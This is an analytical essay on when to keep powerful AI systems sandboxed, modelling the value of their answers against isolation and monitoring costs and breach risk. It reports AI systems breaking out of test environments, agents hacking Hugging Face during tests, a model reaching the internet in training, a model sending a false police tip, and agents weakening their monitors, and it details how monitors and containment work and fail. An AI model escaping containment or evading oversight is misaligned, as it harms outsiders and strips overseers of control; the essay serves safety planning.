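# When to keep a powerful AI system in a sandbox: weighing the worth of its answers against monitoring costs and the risk of wider access

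## What is being decided

Much of an AI system's work is giving people information, such as a proof, a forecast, a diagnosis, a design for a molecule or a list of faults in a piece of software. Other work requires the system to act, for example by sending messages, buying goods or running a laboratory instrument. An operator who mainly wants answers, unlike one who wants the system to act, can keep it in a sandbox and let people take the answers out. A sandbox is a computing environment from which the system can affect the outside world only through channels its operators allow.

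There are three options: not running the system, running it in a sandbox, or connecting it, which means giving it live internet access or control of physical equipment. Each use needs its own decision, so one model may need several. A hospital could give its hard cases to a sandboxed copy of a model while another copy, with internet access, handles appointments.

Deciding whether to sandbox a model is different from deciding who can use it. A company could let millions of people use a sandboxed model, or limit a model to employees and give it access to the whole internet. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, relaying a report by the news site Axios, describes a debate about who gets to use new models. In November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, were debating whether to release them to the public, keep them for internal use or stop developing them.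 Internal use can still put outsiders at risk if the model isn't well isolated. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, were running in OpenAI's own tests rather than working for a customer.

### Degrees of access

Access comes in degrees, and five of them cover most cases.

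The tightest sandbox is an air gap, where the machines have no outside network connection. The system can compute, read files that staff have loaded, and put its answers on a screen or a disk. Staff have to bring in every new paper or data set by hand. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that air-gapping would require research teams to work at the data centres.

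The next option is an offline copy of the web, made up of stored pages and simulated services that a sandboxed system can use without touching live sites. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it now trains its most advanced models on one. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) links the change to a series of incidents. According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents still have web browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but they can exchange messages only with agents that the company has approved. Such a system can look things up and practise using an application, but it cannot read today's news or any page missing from the copy. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* points out that OpenAI's researchers still control their experiments remotely, so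 the system is not air-gapped, and its isolation depends on keeping it off the path that connects them.

A filtered network gives the system real connections, but only to approved destinations. GitLab, whose platform hosts software projects, runs its coding agents this way. Its sandbox intercepts every network request and checks it against a list of domains that an administrator has approved. It also lets the agent write files in only two places. The agent can fetch the current version of a software library or call an approved service, which it could not do with an offline copy. However, GitLab warns that an agent that takes over an approved service can use that service's own connections, so each service on the list may also expose the other systems it connects to. If the sandbox cannot start, the agent's job runs without protection unless an administrator has turned on a setting that prevents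 this.

With live internet access, the system can visit any site and use any account whose password it has or can get. It can send email, spend money, publish text and run programs on rented computers. Many of these actions have effects that remain after the system is switched off, such as an email that has already been sent.

Control of physical equipment comes last. A system that operates a vehicle, a production line or a chemistry laboratory robot can do work that a system limited to writing documents cannot, but it can also injure someone.

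An operator with an air gap, an offline copy or a filtered network is running a sandbox; the other two degrees make a connected system. The filtered network is the doubtful case, because it is hard to say what the filter still prevents once it allows three hundred services rather than three well-understood ones. The degrees are not strictly ordered either. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, sorts isolation along three axes: which tools the system has, how well the host computer withstands an attempt to escape into it, and what the system can reach over the network. A machine can be well isolated on one axis and poorly isolated on another. For example, an air-gapped computer wired to a robot arm is a connected system even though it has no network access.

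How well a given level of restriction isolates a model also depends on how skilled the model is. Security experts told Alspach that ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models most skilled at breaking into computers, since OpenAI's agents had got past such restrictions.

### What survives the trip outside

Suppose a mathematician gives a sandboxed system a conjecture and it prints a proof. The proof is worth as much as the same proof from a connected system, because its value lies in the argument, which any competent reader can check anywhere.

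Suppose a traveller wants to be in Lisbon on Friday. A sandboxed system can work out a good route from stored timetables, but it can't book the journey, because that requires an entry in the airline's computer. The traveller has to make the booking.

Informational value is the value people get from a system's answers, and most real work includes some of it. In planning a trip, for example, the route is an answer, and a person who has it can book the trip in a few minutes. In software security, finding a flaw provides informational value, but someone still has to install the repair on ten thousand servers. It is therefore useful to ask what share of a system's value comes from its answers and how hard it is for people to act on them.

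### Where the idea came from

Philosophers were discussing sandboxing AI well before any system needed it. The blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009) reports on an October 2009 talk by David Chalmers about how machines might come to exceed human intelligence. According to the post, he proposed using simulated evolution inside a virtual world that people create and monitor, and called this both the most plausible route and the safest. One of the rules was to have no red pills, a reference to the pill that lets a character out of the simulation in the film *The Matrix*.

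When Chalmers set the argument out at length in 2010 he was a good deal more doubtful. A world from which nothing leaks, he now held, is impossible or at least pointless. A system is of no use or interest unless it has some effect on people, and the smallest effect it can have is that somebody observes it. But whoever observes it has received information, so something has already leaked. The observers also hold the keys, since they can give the system the internet or a body whenever they like. If it can talk to them, it can describe the diseases it would cure once they let it out. If it cannot talk but has read what humans write, it may understand its observers well enough to behave in whatever way gets it released. One would therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well, and even the design of the virtual world gives hints about the designers. (On this last point he has some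 recent support: AISI denied an agent nearly all outside network access, and the agent still worked out which organisation was running it.)

Chalmers directed his argument about unavoidable leaks mainly at systems far more intelligent than their keepers. For earlier and weaker systems he still recommended virtual worlds, because even an imperfect barrier gives people time to watch a system before it has any control over their affairs. The first step of his argument also applies to the present decision, because the leak he thought unavoidable consists of the answers the operator runs the system to get. No sandbox can eliminate the effect of those answers without making them worthless.

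In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, at the University of Oxford, considered an oracle, an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They criticised various methods of controlling it and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be potentially dangerous. One reason, from Chalmers's argument, is that people act on what they read, so some later designs also restrict the answers.

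An oracle is a system that affects the world only through its answers, and a sandbox is the set of controls that keeps it to that role. The distinction matters now that developers build models to browse the web and operate applications, because such a model is an oracle only while its sandbox works.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) is about the container itself, in which developers could test systems of unknown motives and abilities. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches people at most mental tasks.) Developers test a system to learn whether it is dangerous, but if it is, the test may be dangerous too. The paper's example is a system trained only to get high scores at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already used bugs in that game to run their own code and set the score to the largest number the field can hold. A more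 capable system might do the same, then find a flaw in the software around the game and run code on the server underneath. It would have broken out of two environments to score points, without needing any ill will.

An air gap alone does not solve this. A system could still falsify the record of its own test or tamper with the hardware so that something persists into the next test. Staff may make an unplanned connection to get around a technical problem. Computers also emit radio signals, which a program could in principle shape by adjusting its calculations. Babcock and colleagues therefore also asked for logs that the system cannot alter, automatic checks that shut it down, runs that developers can repeat exactly, and a way to restore the machine to a clean state afterwards. They proposed several overlapping barriers so that a single flaw would not defeat the containment.

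They also graded containment by the burden it imposes. Light containment is about as much trouble as adopting a new software library. Medium containment noticeably compromises performance or ease of development, and heavy containment severely hinders the system's development, performance or usefulness. An operator who chooses a sandbox also has to choose among these levels.

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, saw containment as a tool for testing and developing systems that would eventually be safe without it, and said it was not a long-term solution. Every major sandboxing product they examined had shown critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They also worried that if a secure container was inconvenient, researchers might break something essential to get around its limitations. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability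 of AI*, took a harder line and considered restricted environments temporary measures at best for superintelligence.

In all of this work, the sandbox has to contain the system only until testing ends. An operator who relies on a system's answers needs the sandbox to contain it for years while it works, and has to pay for that throughout, so it makes sense to estimate both the benefits and the risks per year.

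### The six quantities

V is the yearly value the system would have if connected, from both its answers and its actions, before subtracting any costs or harm. The share of V that the system can still provide from the sandbox, through answers alone, is r, so a sandboxed system yields r × V. For example, a connected system might be worth $10 million a year to a software firm (this figure and those that follow are invented). If $7 million of that comes from reports on flaws and the rest from installing repairs, and the reports lose no value in leaving the sandbox, r is 0.7.

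M, the monitoring cost, is the cost of isolating the system, watching it and responding to alerts for a year. It includes equipment and staff, and staff are the main expense where someone has to read the alerts.

A breach is any unauthorised effect the AI system has on outside systems or people other than through its answers. If a breach has probability p each year and would cause damage D, the expected yearly loss is p × D. With p at 0.02 and D at $50 million, that is $1 million a year, though the firm would lose nothing in about forty-nine years out of fifty and $50 million in the other. If the risk stays the same and each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one breach in ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. An insurer covering hundreds of such systems could treat the $1 million as a running cost, but a firm that a single breach would bankrupt also has to consider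 D by itself.

The operator has to estimate p and D separately for the sandboxed system and the connected one, since connecting the system changes both. Only some of a connected system's outside effects are breaches. For example, letters that an agent has permission to send to customers are part of V, but breaking into a supplier's server to find the customers' addresses is a breach.

H is the answer harm, the expected yearly harm that the answers do through error, manipulation or misuse. It includes the harm from a wrong diagnosis that a doctor follows, or from a report on software flaws that reaches a criminal. H is already an average, so it needs no separate probability. Unlike the breach terms, H does not fall when the sandbox is made more secure, because the answers are allowed to leave it.

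If the operator does not run the system, it yields no value and these costs and harms are zero. If the operator does run it, heavier containment should lower p, but it raises M and may also lower r if it makes the answers slower or worse.

This analysis leaves out the risk that someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run a copy. Protecting the weights from thieves is a different job from keeping the system contained, although an air gap helps with both. An operator could contain a system perfectly and still lose the weights to an employee with a disk drive, and the file could be stolen even if nobody ever ran the model. The risk of theft therefore has little bearing on which of the three courses to take. But if the system copies its own weights to an outside machine, that is a breach, and the damage is counted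 in D.

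## How much of the value survives in the sandbox

The share of value that survives in the sandbox, r, varies so much between uses that a single estimate for a whole system helps little. A system that proves theorems loses almost none of its value in a sandbox, while one that trades stocks loses nearly all of it. It is better to estimate r for each use and then average the estimates, weighted by value.

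### Estimating r

To estimate how much value survives, an evaluator can first list what people would do with the connected system and put a yearly value on each use. The next step is to check whether someone could carry the result out as text or a file and use it later. A draft contract and a set of engineering drawings pass this test. Haggling with a supplier over the phone fails, because each offer depends on what the supplier has just said. Uses that fail get a value of zero for now.

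The uses that pass still lose some value because of old data, delay, limited reading time and answers that nobody can check. For each of these causes, an evaluator can estimate the fraction of the use's value that remains. A loss counts only if a connected system would have avoided it.

A model's built-in knowledge ends with its training data. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a cutoff of May 2026 for Claude Opus 5, so the model was already about two months out of date when Anthropic launched it in July. Staff can load newer documents into the sandbox, and an offline copy of the web narrows the gap further, at a cost. A two-month gap makes no difference to a theorem, but a list of known software flaws goes out of date within days.

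Delay matters when an answer loses value quickly. If staff carry files across an air gap once a day, a question that just misses one transfer waits a day for the next, and any follow-up waits for another transfer. A team designing a drug may hardly notice the delay, but a team chasing an intruder through its network needs the answer within minutes.

People also have limited time to read the system's reports. Five engineers who each check four reports a day can check 4,400 in a working year of 220 days. If the system could produce 20,000, they would check 22 per cent of them, but would keep a larger share of the value by starting with the most serious flaws. The other 15,600 reports are a loss from sandboxing only if the connected system would have used them without a person reading them, for instance by repairing the flaws itself.

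A careful reader won't act on an answer that nobody can check. A sandboxed system can't test its answer on a live service, as a connected one sometimes can. But some answers are easy to check even though they were hard to find, such as the factors of a large number, which anyone can multiply back together. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with this point and with a second method for harder cases, which is to spend more effort checking a random sample. If an expert checks 100 random answers from a large batch and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 3 per cent. That is good evidence that ordinary errors are uncommon, but weak evidence that a single rare answer is right when a mistake in it would do great harm.

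For the software firm in the earlier example, the table splits the reports on flaws into three uses and applies the discounts. Both the discounts and the dollar figures are invented.

| Use | Value if connected ($m) | Left after old data | Left after delay | Left after reading limits | Left after checking | Value in the sandbox ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the firm's own code | 4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.24 |
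| Flaws in outside software it uses | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.30 |
| Forecasts of which flaws attackers will use | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Installing repairs | 3 | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Total | 10 | | | | | 4.74 |

Here r is 0.47, well below the earlier 0.7, which ignored these losses. Dropping the forecasts altogether would lower r by only 0.02, but r would fall to 0.37 if delay left 0.6 of the value of the reports on the firm's own code, instead of 0.9. The firm should therefore focus on estimating that delay. Multiplying the fractions assumes that the losses are separate, but they often overlap. A late answer is usually also out of date, so counting both losses in full makes r too low.

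The firm can raise r, the share of the system's value that survives in the sandbox, by having the system write instructions that staff carry out. Suppose the system writes a script that installs the repairs, and staff run it. If the work is worth $3 million a year and costs $2 million in wages, another $1 million of value survives each year and r rises to 0.57.

### What an answer is worth

When an answer guides a decision, we can calculate its value in the table with a standard method that Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, set out in 1966. This value, called the value of information, is the difference between the average outcome when people decide with the answer and the average outcome when they decide without it.

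A hypothetical firm has 100 candidate drugs, of which 20 will work, but it does not know which. Each trial costs 50, and each drug that works brings in 200. Running all 100 trials would cost 5,000 and bring in 4,000, so without advice the firm runs none and earns nothing.

Suppose an AI system recommends 80 per cent of the good candidates and 10 per cent of the bad ones, which comes to 16 good and 8 bad. The 24 trials cost 1,200 and the 16 successes pay 3,200, so the advice is worth 2,000, or 20 per candidate. A perfect adviser would recommend only the 20 good ones, for a gain of 3,000, or 30 per candidate, which is the most that any advice about these drugs can be worth.

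Advice has value only when it changes what someone does. If the firm's managers don't trust the system and still run no trials, even perfect advice is worth nothing. The same adviser is also worth less to a firm that was already doing well. If half the candidates were good, the firm would earn 5,000 without advice by running every trial. With advice it would earn 5,750, so the advice would add only 7.5 per candidate.

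Accuracy on the bad candidates also matters. If the system still found 80 per cent of the good drugs but also recommended 60 per cent of the bad ones, following its advice would only break even.

Suppose a connected system could run the trials itself, with laboratory robots, for 40 each instead of 50. The 24 recommended candidates would then yield 2,240, compared with 2,000 when people run the trials on a sandboxed system's advice, so r would be 2,000/2,240, or about 0.89. Most of the gain comes from choosing the right trials, and a sandboxed system can provide that choice as a short list.

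Getting people to trust the answers is often the hard part, and this is easier in mathematics because a computer can check proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an AI model, many with computer-checked proofs. A proof-checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so readers don't need to trust whoever wrote it. They still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, but that is usually much less work than reading the proof. Mathematicians have to check the other manuscripts themselves, and with hundreds arriving at once, their limited reading time becomes the main reason the output loses value.

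Few other fields have anything like a proof checker. Software comes fairly close, since an engineer can confirm a reported flaw by running a test that triggers it. But a forecast of next year's copper demand can only be judged by the forecaster's record, and a new system has no record.

### How people use AI now

The most detailed public evidence on how much AI use is informational comes from OpenAI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analysed one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on the company's consumer plans, held between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted the messages, so no researcher had to read them. It classed 49 per cent as asking, where the user wanted information or advice, and 40 per cent as doing, where the user wanted ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task. In the other 11 per cent, users expressed a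 view or feeling and wanted neither. Doing was more common at work, at 56 per cent of messages against 35 per cent for asking.

A sandboxed system can still do many of the tasks that the researchers class as "doing". Their examples include rewriting an email, pulling names and dates out of a text into a table, and writing a configuration file for a program, all of which give the user text. Writing tasks of this sort accounted for nearly 35 per cent of all work messages. About two-thirds of all writing requests, at work or elsewhere, were to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user had supplied, so most of them need no outside data.

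Looking things up is the use most at risk in a sandbox. Its share of messages grew from 14 to 24 per cent over the year to July 2025. Chatterji and colleagues describe it as a close substitute for web search, and it includes questions about current events and products. An air-gapped system would answer many of those badly, though an offline copy of the web would help with questions that don't depend on the latest news.

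Newer figures suggest a shift towards doing, at least at work. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it, where asking is still the largest category. Its examples of doing are editing, coding and analysis, which mostly produce files, although OpenAI presents the shift as a move from answers to action. The fastest-growing work tasks in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) were also informational: content creation, health documentation and information retrieval.

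These data leave out much of the use in which AI systems take actions. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, excludes company accounts and Codex, the firm's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical uses. In the earlier study, technical help fell from 12 per cent of messages to about 5 per cent in a year. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had moved to coding agents and to software that calls the models directly. Counting messages also gives a recipe the same weight as a report that decides a merger. For consumer chat, r is probably high, perhaps above 0.8, but a company that wants agents to run its purchasing can learn very little from these figures.

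### Models without web tools

Developers sometimes test the same model with and without web access, which gives a rough measure of what the web adds. One such test is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8 per cent without tools and 64.7 per cent with them, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on how Anthropic ran the test. Without tools, the model therefore kept 88 per cent of the score it got with them. The later Mythos 5 scored 59.0 and 64.5 per cent, and so kept 91 per cent, according to a reader's summary of Anthropic's *System Card*, which describes the model and its test results.

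Other models lose more of their score without tools. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists DeepSeek's own figures for its V4-Pro-0813 model as 60.0 with tools and 42.7 without them, so it kept only 71 per cent of its score.

In some ways the comparison understates what a sandboxed system can do. Anthropic's tools included running code as well as searching the web, and a sandboxed system can run code. Some of the gain from the web may also come from finding the exam's answers online. Anthropic blocked known sources of the answers, had another model look for cheating in the transcripts, and marked confirmed cases wrong. Anthropic (2026) later improved the check, found three cases it had missed for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and cut that model's score from 53.1 to 53.0 per cent.

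In another way, the comparison understates the loss from sandboxing, because exam questions have settled answers and outdated data does little harm. A test on this month's prices would show a far greater loss. The scores are most useful for estimating r when the work resembles the exam, as research and technical advice often do.

Some buyers can only use AI offline. Classified facilities already pay for models that run without an outside connection. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* describes a wider group of governments and institutions that cannot send their data abroad or use another company's cloud, and recommends models whose weights they can download and run themselves. The facilities' spending suggests that the answers are worth more to them than the cost of running the model. It doesn't show that an offline model keeps most of the value of a connected one, because they could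 never choose a connected one. A facility might pay for an offline model even if it provided only a third of that value. These buyers also isolate the model mainly to protect their data, and may give it wide access to their internal network.

### The case for systems that act

Branwen argues that systems that only advise will lose out to systems that act. Branwen's essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, who had suggested modeling advanced AI on Google Maps. As Karnofsky describes them, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would best serve some goal. The tool then shows the result to a person, who can use or ignore it, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, and that an advanced tool would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

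Branwen's reply is partly economic. People who ask for directions would rather be driven to their destination. Human checks also slow the process down. If a check takes half the time of a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the whole process. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the steps you don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get.

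The law implies that r can fall as systems improve. Suppose a system takes four days to do a job and a person then spends one day checking it. If value is proportional to the number of jobs finished, and a connected system would skip the check, the sandboxed system finishes four-fifths as many jobs, so r is 0.8. If the system becomes ten times faster, a job takes 0.4 days without the check and 1.4 days with it, so r drops to about 0.29. More reviewers could work in parallel, but the firm would have to pay them.

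A human check can even make the result worse. Branwen reports that in advanced chess, where people play with computer help, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games from around 2007. There is also little doubt that current systems can act. Mythos 5 scored 85.0 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating computer applications, according to the summary of Anthropic's *System Card*.

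This part of the argument is right about trading and other work where most of the value comes from speed. It is weaker where people would check the system's answers even if it were connected. If a hospital has a doctor review every diagnosis either way, sandboxing the system adds no review time.

Branwen also argues that acting makes a system better at answering. A system that can choose which examples to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next will learn more than one that only receives data. The essay's best example is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. It reached professional strength by predicting moves from human games, but became better than any human only after playing against itself.

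However, AlphaGo played those games inside a computer, and most of the actions on Branwen's list, such as choosing training examples or adjusting a network's design, also take place inside one. A sandbox allows all of these, and OpenAI is relying on this in its offline training. Campbell reports that the company considers live internet access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", even though many of its recent models are meant to power agents that browse the web and use applications. A sandbox does prevent an AI from learning about the world by changing it, for instance by running a new chemical experiment and planning the next one from the result. For experimental science, r should reflect this loss, which could be large.

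Another, more abstract argument is that an agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, so it can do whatever a tool can do and sometimes more. Branwen adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. If it does, r cannot be greater than 1. But this comparison covers only what the two systems can achieve, before subtracting any damage from a breach, so we can't conclude from it that connecting a system is worthwhile.

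OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) says that "nearly all of the societal utility of model weights stems from their online use". The company was explaining why weights are hard to protect from thieves, and "online use" meant that customers and researchers must be able to reach the computers holding them. A sandbox can allow that, so the statement does not imply that r is close to zero, though it seems to when read alone. In the same document, OpenAI favoured network isolation that lets AI systems work offline for the most sensitive work, but noted that it would not suit internet-facing tools.

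If an air gap means people must be in the building to ask a question, everyone elsewhere gets nothing. For a consumer product, r, the share of the system's value that survives in the sandbox, would then be close to zero. A sandbox that accepts questions over a narrow, monitored connection avoids most of that loss, so the operator should estimate r separately for each kind of sandbox.

A sandbox also limits which plans an operator can use. *Tools want to become agents*, an online post, imagines asking an advisory system for the best plan to reach some goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the system itself, which may be better at the work than any employee, so the best plan may be to put the system in charge of the work. An operator who intends to keep the sandbox closed has to ask for the best plan that people can carry out themselves. If that plan would bring in $600,000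 and the one run by the system would bring in $1 million, then r for this use is 0.6, even though the plan itself leaves the sandbox as an ordinary document.

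## What isolation and monitoring cost

The software firm in the earlier example retains $4.74 million of value a year by keeping its system in a sandbox. It has to pay the monitoring cost, M, out of that. Part of M is fixed, and the rest grows with use.

Suppose a firm's system does 150,000 tasks a year and each takes $10 of computing power. The firm's budget might look like this (all figures are invented). Red-teaming means having people or AI systems attack the firm's own safeguards to find weak points.

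| Item | Does it grow with use? | Yearly cost ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Building and maintaining the sandbox | No | 300,000 |
| Keeping the offline copy of the web up to date | No | 50,000 |
| Red-teaming | No, but every change to the model or the sandbox adds to it | 150,000 |
| People on call | Only when there are more alerts than they can handle | 200,000 |
| Computing power for monitors | Yes | 300,000 |
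| Total | | 1,000,000 |

M is about $6.70 per task. If the firm ran only 15,000 tasks, the monitors would cost $30,000, but the other $700,000 would stay the same, so M would rise to nearly $49. For an operator with only a few questions a day, the sandbox may cost more than the answers are worth.

Delay and harder research also cost money, though no one bills for them. Delay here means only the time when the system is switched off or not yet in service, because the time people wait for an answer to cross the barrier already counts against r, the share of value that remains in the sandbox.

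### Building the barrier

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, is the best public account of the engineering. OpenAI had to rebuild its research systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the paper reports "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no dollar figure. The company first stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one to decide which could resume.

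Meanwhile, engineers put model-written programs in stronger sandboxes. They removed services that many workloads shared and cut back permissions that stayed on when nobody needed them. They designed the network controls so that an agent that took over one service still could not reach the internet. By mid-August many workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI was moving its safety research first.

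Most of this cost does not depend on how much the system is used, because the barrier has to be as strong for one question as for a million. The cost rises as models get better at breaking into computers, because they need stronger barriers. OpenAI applied its strictest requirements to Astra, which it thought might be able to find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own.

Some security spending does not belong in M. OpenAI listed encryption and better protection for the model's weights among the measures for Astra. These mainly guard against theft, and an operator would need them for a connected system too.

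### Computing power for monitors

OpenAI's monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) it produces. When a detector flags something, automated investigators examine the model's actions, its written reasoning if available, and everything that happened before and after. The investigators need much more computing power than the detectors, so they examine only what the detectors flag.

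In August OpenAI estimated that all this added roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute used to run a model rather than train it. The software firm spends $1.5 million a year running its system, so at 20 per cent its monitors cost $300,000 a year, the figure in the table.

The 20 per cent cost applies only to the work being monitored. If a large developer spends $1 billion a year on inference, monitoring 30 per cent of it would cost $60 million, and monitoring all of it would cost $200 million. In August, OpenAI's rules covered training and tests in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools, along with any use of Astra with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not say what share of its total computing this work made up, so outsiders cannot calculate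 the total cost. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

The training was mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program adjusts it to make successful behaviour more likely. Only the attempts count as inference. If $70 million of a $100 million training run goes on attempts, monitoring that costs 20 per cent of inference spending adds $14 million, or 14 per cent, to the cost of the run.

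An operator that cannot get more chips for monitoring has to do less work instead of spending more money. If the monitors need 20 units of computing for every 100 units of monitored work, then 100 units of computing can support only 100/1.2, or about 83, units of that work, which is a loss of about 17 per cent.

OpenAI also said that the overhead varies a great deal between workloads, which is what one would expect when investigators examine only the flagged activity. Suppose the detectors add 5 per cent, and a full investigation takes as much computing as the activity it examines. If the detectors flag 15 per cent of the activity, the total is 20 per cent. If a stranger set of tasks makes them flag 30 per cent, the total rises to 35 per cent. (This split is invented.)

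The 20 per cent figure may not apply to a firm that rents its model, because OpenAI's detectors use the model's internal activity, which a customer normally cannot see. The firm would need a second model to monitor what the first one writes and does, and the cost would depend on the second model's size and how much it reads.

Operators may also have to review old records. After finding that an earlier search had missed an incident, Anthropic widened its review to roughly 481 million transcripts of what its models had done. At one transcript a minute, eight hours a day, 220 days a year, reading them all would take more than 4,500 people a full year. Anthropic instead began by scanning for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Even at a tenth of a cent per transcript, one pass through all the transcripts would cost about $481,000.

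An operator has to pay for some checks for internet access even when it believes the system had none, because the sandbox may have been misconfigured. A misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment caused three of the incidents that led to Anthropic's review, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* indicates that agents have also weakened or got around their monitors, so part of the budget has to go on protecting the monitors.

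### People on call and time lost

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Keeping one person awake and available at all times means covering 8,760 hours a year. An employee who works 220 eight-hour days covers 1,760, so one post takes five people. At $200,000 each, they would cost $1 million, as much as the software firm's entire budget for M. The firm's $200,000 would pay only for existing engineers to take turns carrying a pager, and they would respond more slowly at night. OpenAI appears to have better cover. When a model in training reached the live internet in September, the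 monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

False alarms cost more if staff have to pause training whenever they are unsure. If a training run uses $50,000 of computing an hour, and twice a month staff need four hours to clear an alert, the chips stand idle for 96 hours a year, which costs $4.8 million. A more sensitive monitor catches more real problems, but it uses more computing and stops the run more often.

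Longer pauses can cost far more. OpenAI's August post disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The company stopped frontier training again on September 20 and restarted on October 1. The two pauses total about 25 days between July and early October, though they did not cover exactly the same work. The computing power was not all wasted, because OpenAI ran smaller training jobs and tested its own safeguards by attacking them in the meantime.

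The cost of such a delay depends mainly on whether the developer loses income or only receives it later. Suppose a developer expects a model to earn $1 billion a year. If a newer model will replace it on a fixed date, a two-week delay loses two weeks of income, or about $38 million. If the whole schedule moves back by two weeks, the developer gets the same income two weeks later, which costs about $4 million at an interest rate of 10 per cent. The software firm would lose 2/52 of $4.74 million, or about $180,000, if it switched off the sandboxed system for two weeks, which would raise M from $1 million to about $1.2 million for that year.

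Paperwork adds further delay. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the risks are acceptable, as in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow model releases.

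### Why a sandbox can be cheaper to watch

A connected system does more things that someone has to check. In a well-built sandbox, any attempt to reach an unapproved address is a warning sign, and a simple program can detect it. A connected system that reads websites, sends email and buys goods may make thousands of legitimate connections a day. To tell a bad connection from these, a monitor needs to know what the user asked for and what the system had permission to do. Many of the effects occur on other people's computers, where the operator can't read the logs.

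Two cases from 2026 fit this explanation. OpenAI's monitors took 15 minutes to flag the September connection, which should not have existed. Anthropic took from July 18 to September 28 to discover that a model with permission to visit live websites had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The false tip was harder to spot, since the model had been told not to log in or share personal information, but nothing in its instructions ruled out submitting a form. The companies monitored their models differently, so the cases are only weak evidence.

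If the software firm connected its system, it could save the $350,000 it spends on the sandbox and the offline copy. But suppose it then paid someone to check the outside effects of one task in ten, at $50 a check. That would add an average of $5 per task to the $2 for computing. With 150,000 tasks a year, M would be the remaining $350,000 in fixed costs plus $1.05 million, or $1.4 million, compared with $1 million in the sandbox. The two arrangements cost the same at 70,000 tasks a year, and the connected system is cheaper to monitor below that.

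The comparison assumes that the firm makes these checks. If it connects the system and doesn't watch it, M will be low, but a breach will be more likely and may last longer.

A sandboxed model still needs monitoring. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools. The company says that as a model gains wider access, it depends more on alignment (training the model to behave as intended) and on other controls. An operator that gives a sandboxed model wider access therefore has to spend more on alignment and these controls.

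### The decisions of October 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded in October that live internet access was not worth the risk for much of their internal work. They cut off different activities, and each kept some connections.

On October 9 Anthropic removed live internet access from all its internal evaluations, its tests of what its models can do and how they behave, after finding that models had misused real websites during such tests. According to Search Engine Journal, the restriction had previously covered only cybersecurity evaluations and some other high-risk ones. Anthropic will keep the wider restriction until it has confirmed that its safeguards reliably catch this behaviour.

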